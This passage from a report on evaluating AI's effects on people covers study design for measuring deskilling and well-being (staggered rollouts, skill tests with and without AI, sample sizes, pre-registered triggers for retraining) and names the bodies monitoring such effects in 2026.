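Some measurements are impossible once everyone has the tool, so an evaluator has to plan them before release. A hospital group that can't install an AI system everywhere at once can randomly choose which sites get it first. The later sites form a comparison group with little extra effort, but only until they get the system too, so the comparison can't reveal harm that takes longer than the rollout to appear. In a chatbot trial, the comparison group can use chatbots anyway, so the French trial measured the effect of extra use rather than the effect of use compared with none. Kirk and colleagues gave a separate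 group of 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again a month later.

Studies should test people's skill without the AI before it is introduced, while they are using it, and after a period without it. The Norwegian trial lacked the second test, and the Polish study lacked the third. These tests also have to be large. A study needs about 1,400 examinations before and 1,400 after to have an 80% chance of identifying a change in detection rate from 30% to 35%. The Norwegian trial had that many only when it combined both groups of doctors.

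The evaluator should also fix the indicators in advance, as Fréget and colleagues did in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), their study plan. Otherwise, an evaluator with two measures of loneliness can report whichever gives the preferred answer. A good plan also specifies what result will trigger action. Suppose the aquifer's operator keeps a crew that can run the pumps by hand, and tests the crew every quarter in 20 simulated droughts with the AI off. Before the operator adopted the AI, the crew slowed the pumps in time in 95% of droughts. The operator agrees to retrain the crew if it succeeds in 16 or fewer of the 20.

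If the crew's skill hasn't changed, each test has a 1.6% chance of triggering retraining, which adds up to a 27% chance of at least one false alarm over five years. If the crew's success rate has dropped to 80%, two quarterly tests have an 83% chance of catching the decline. Unnecessary retraining costs little, so it is sensible to accept some false alarms in order to catch real declines.

### Who is watching in 2026

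Much of the work so far consists of fixed-term studies. The UK AI Security Institute ran the four-week attachment trials with Oxford, and OpenAI worked with MIT on *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The AI Trials Observatory, which began publishing in November 2026, keeps an updated review of randomised trials on how AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs.

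Norway's national endoscopy registry comes closer to continuous monitoring because it routinely records what doctors find, and the Norwegian trial drew on those records. Anthropic analyses samples of conversations with its Claude models. Velez and colleagues note that in its sample of 250,000 US conversations from late September 2026, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting. Companies have the fullest records of how people use their models, but a chat log rarely shows whether someone has stopped seeing friends or can still do a job without help. Finding that out requires surveying and testing users.
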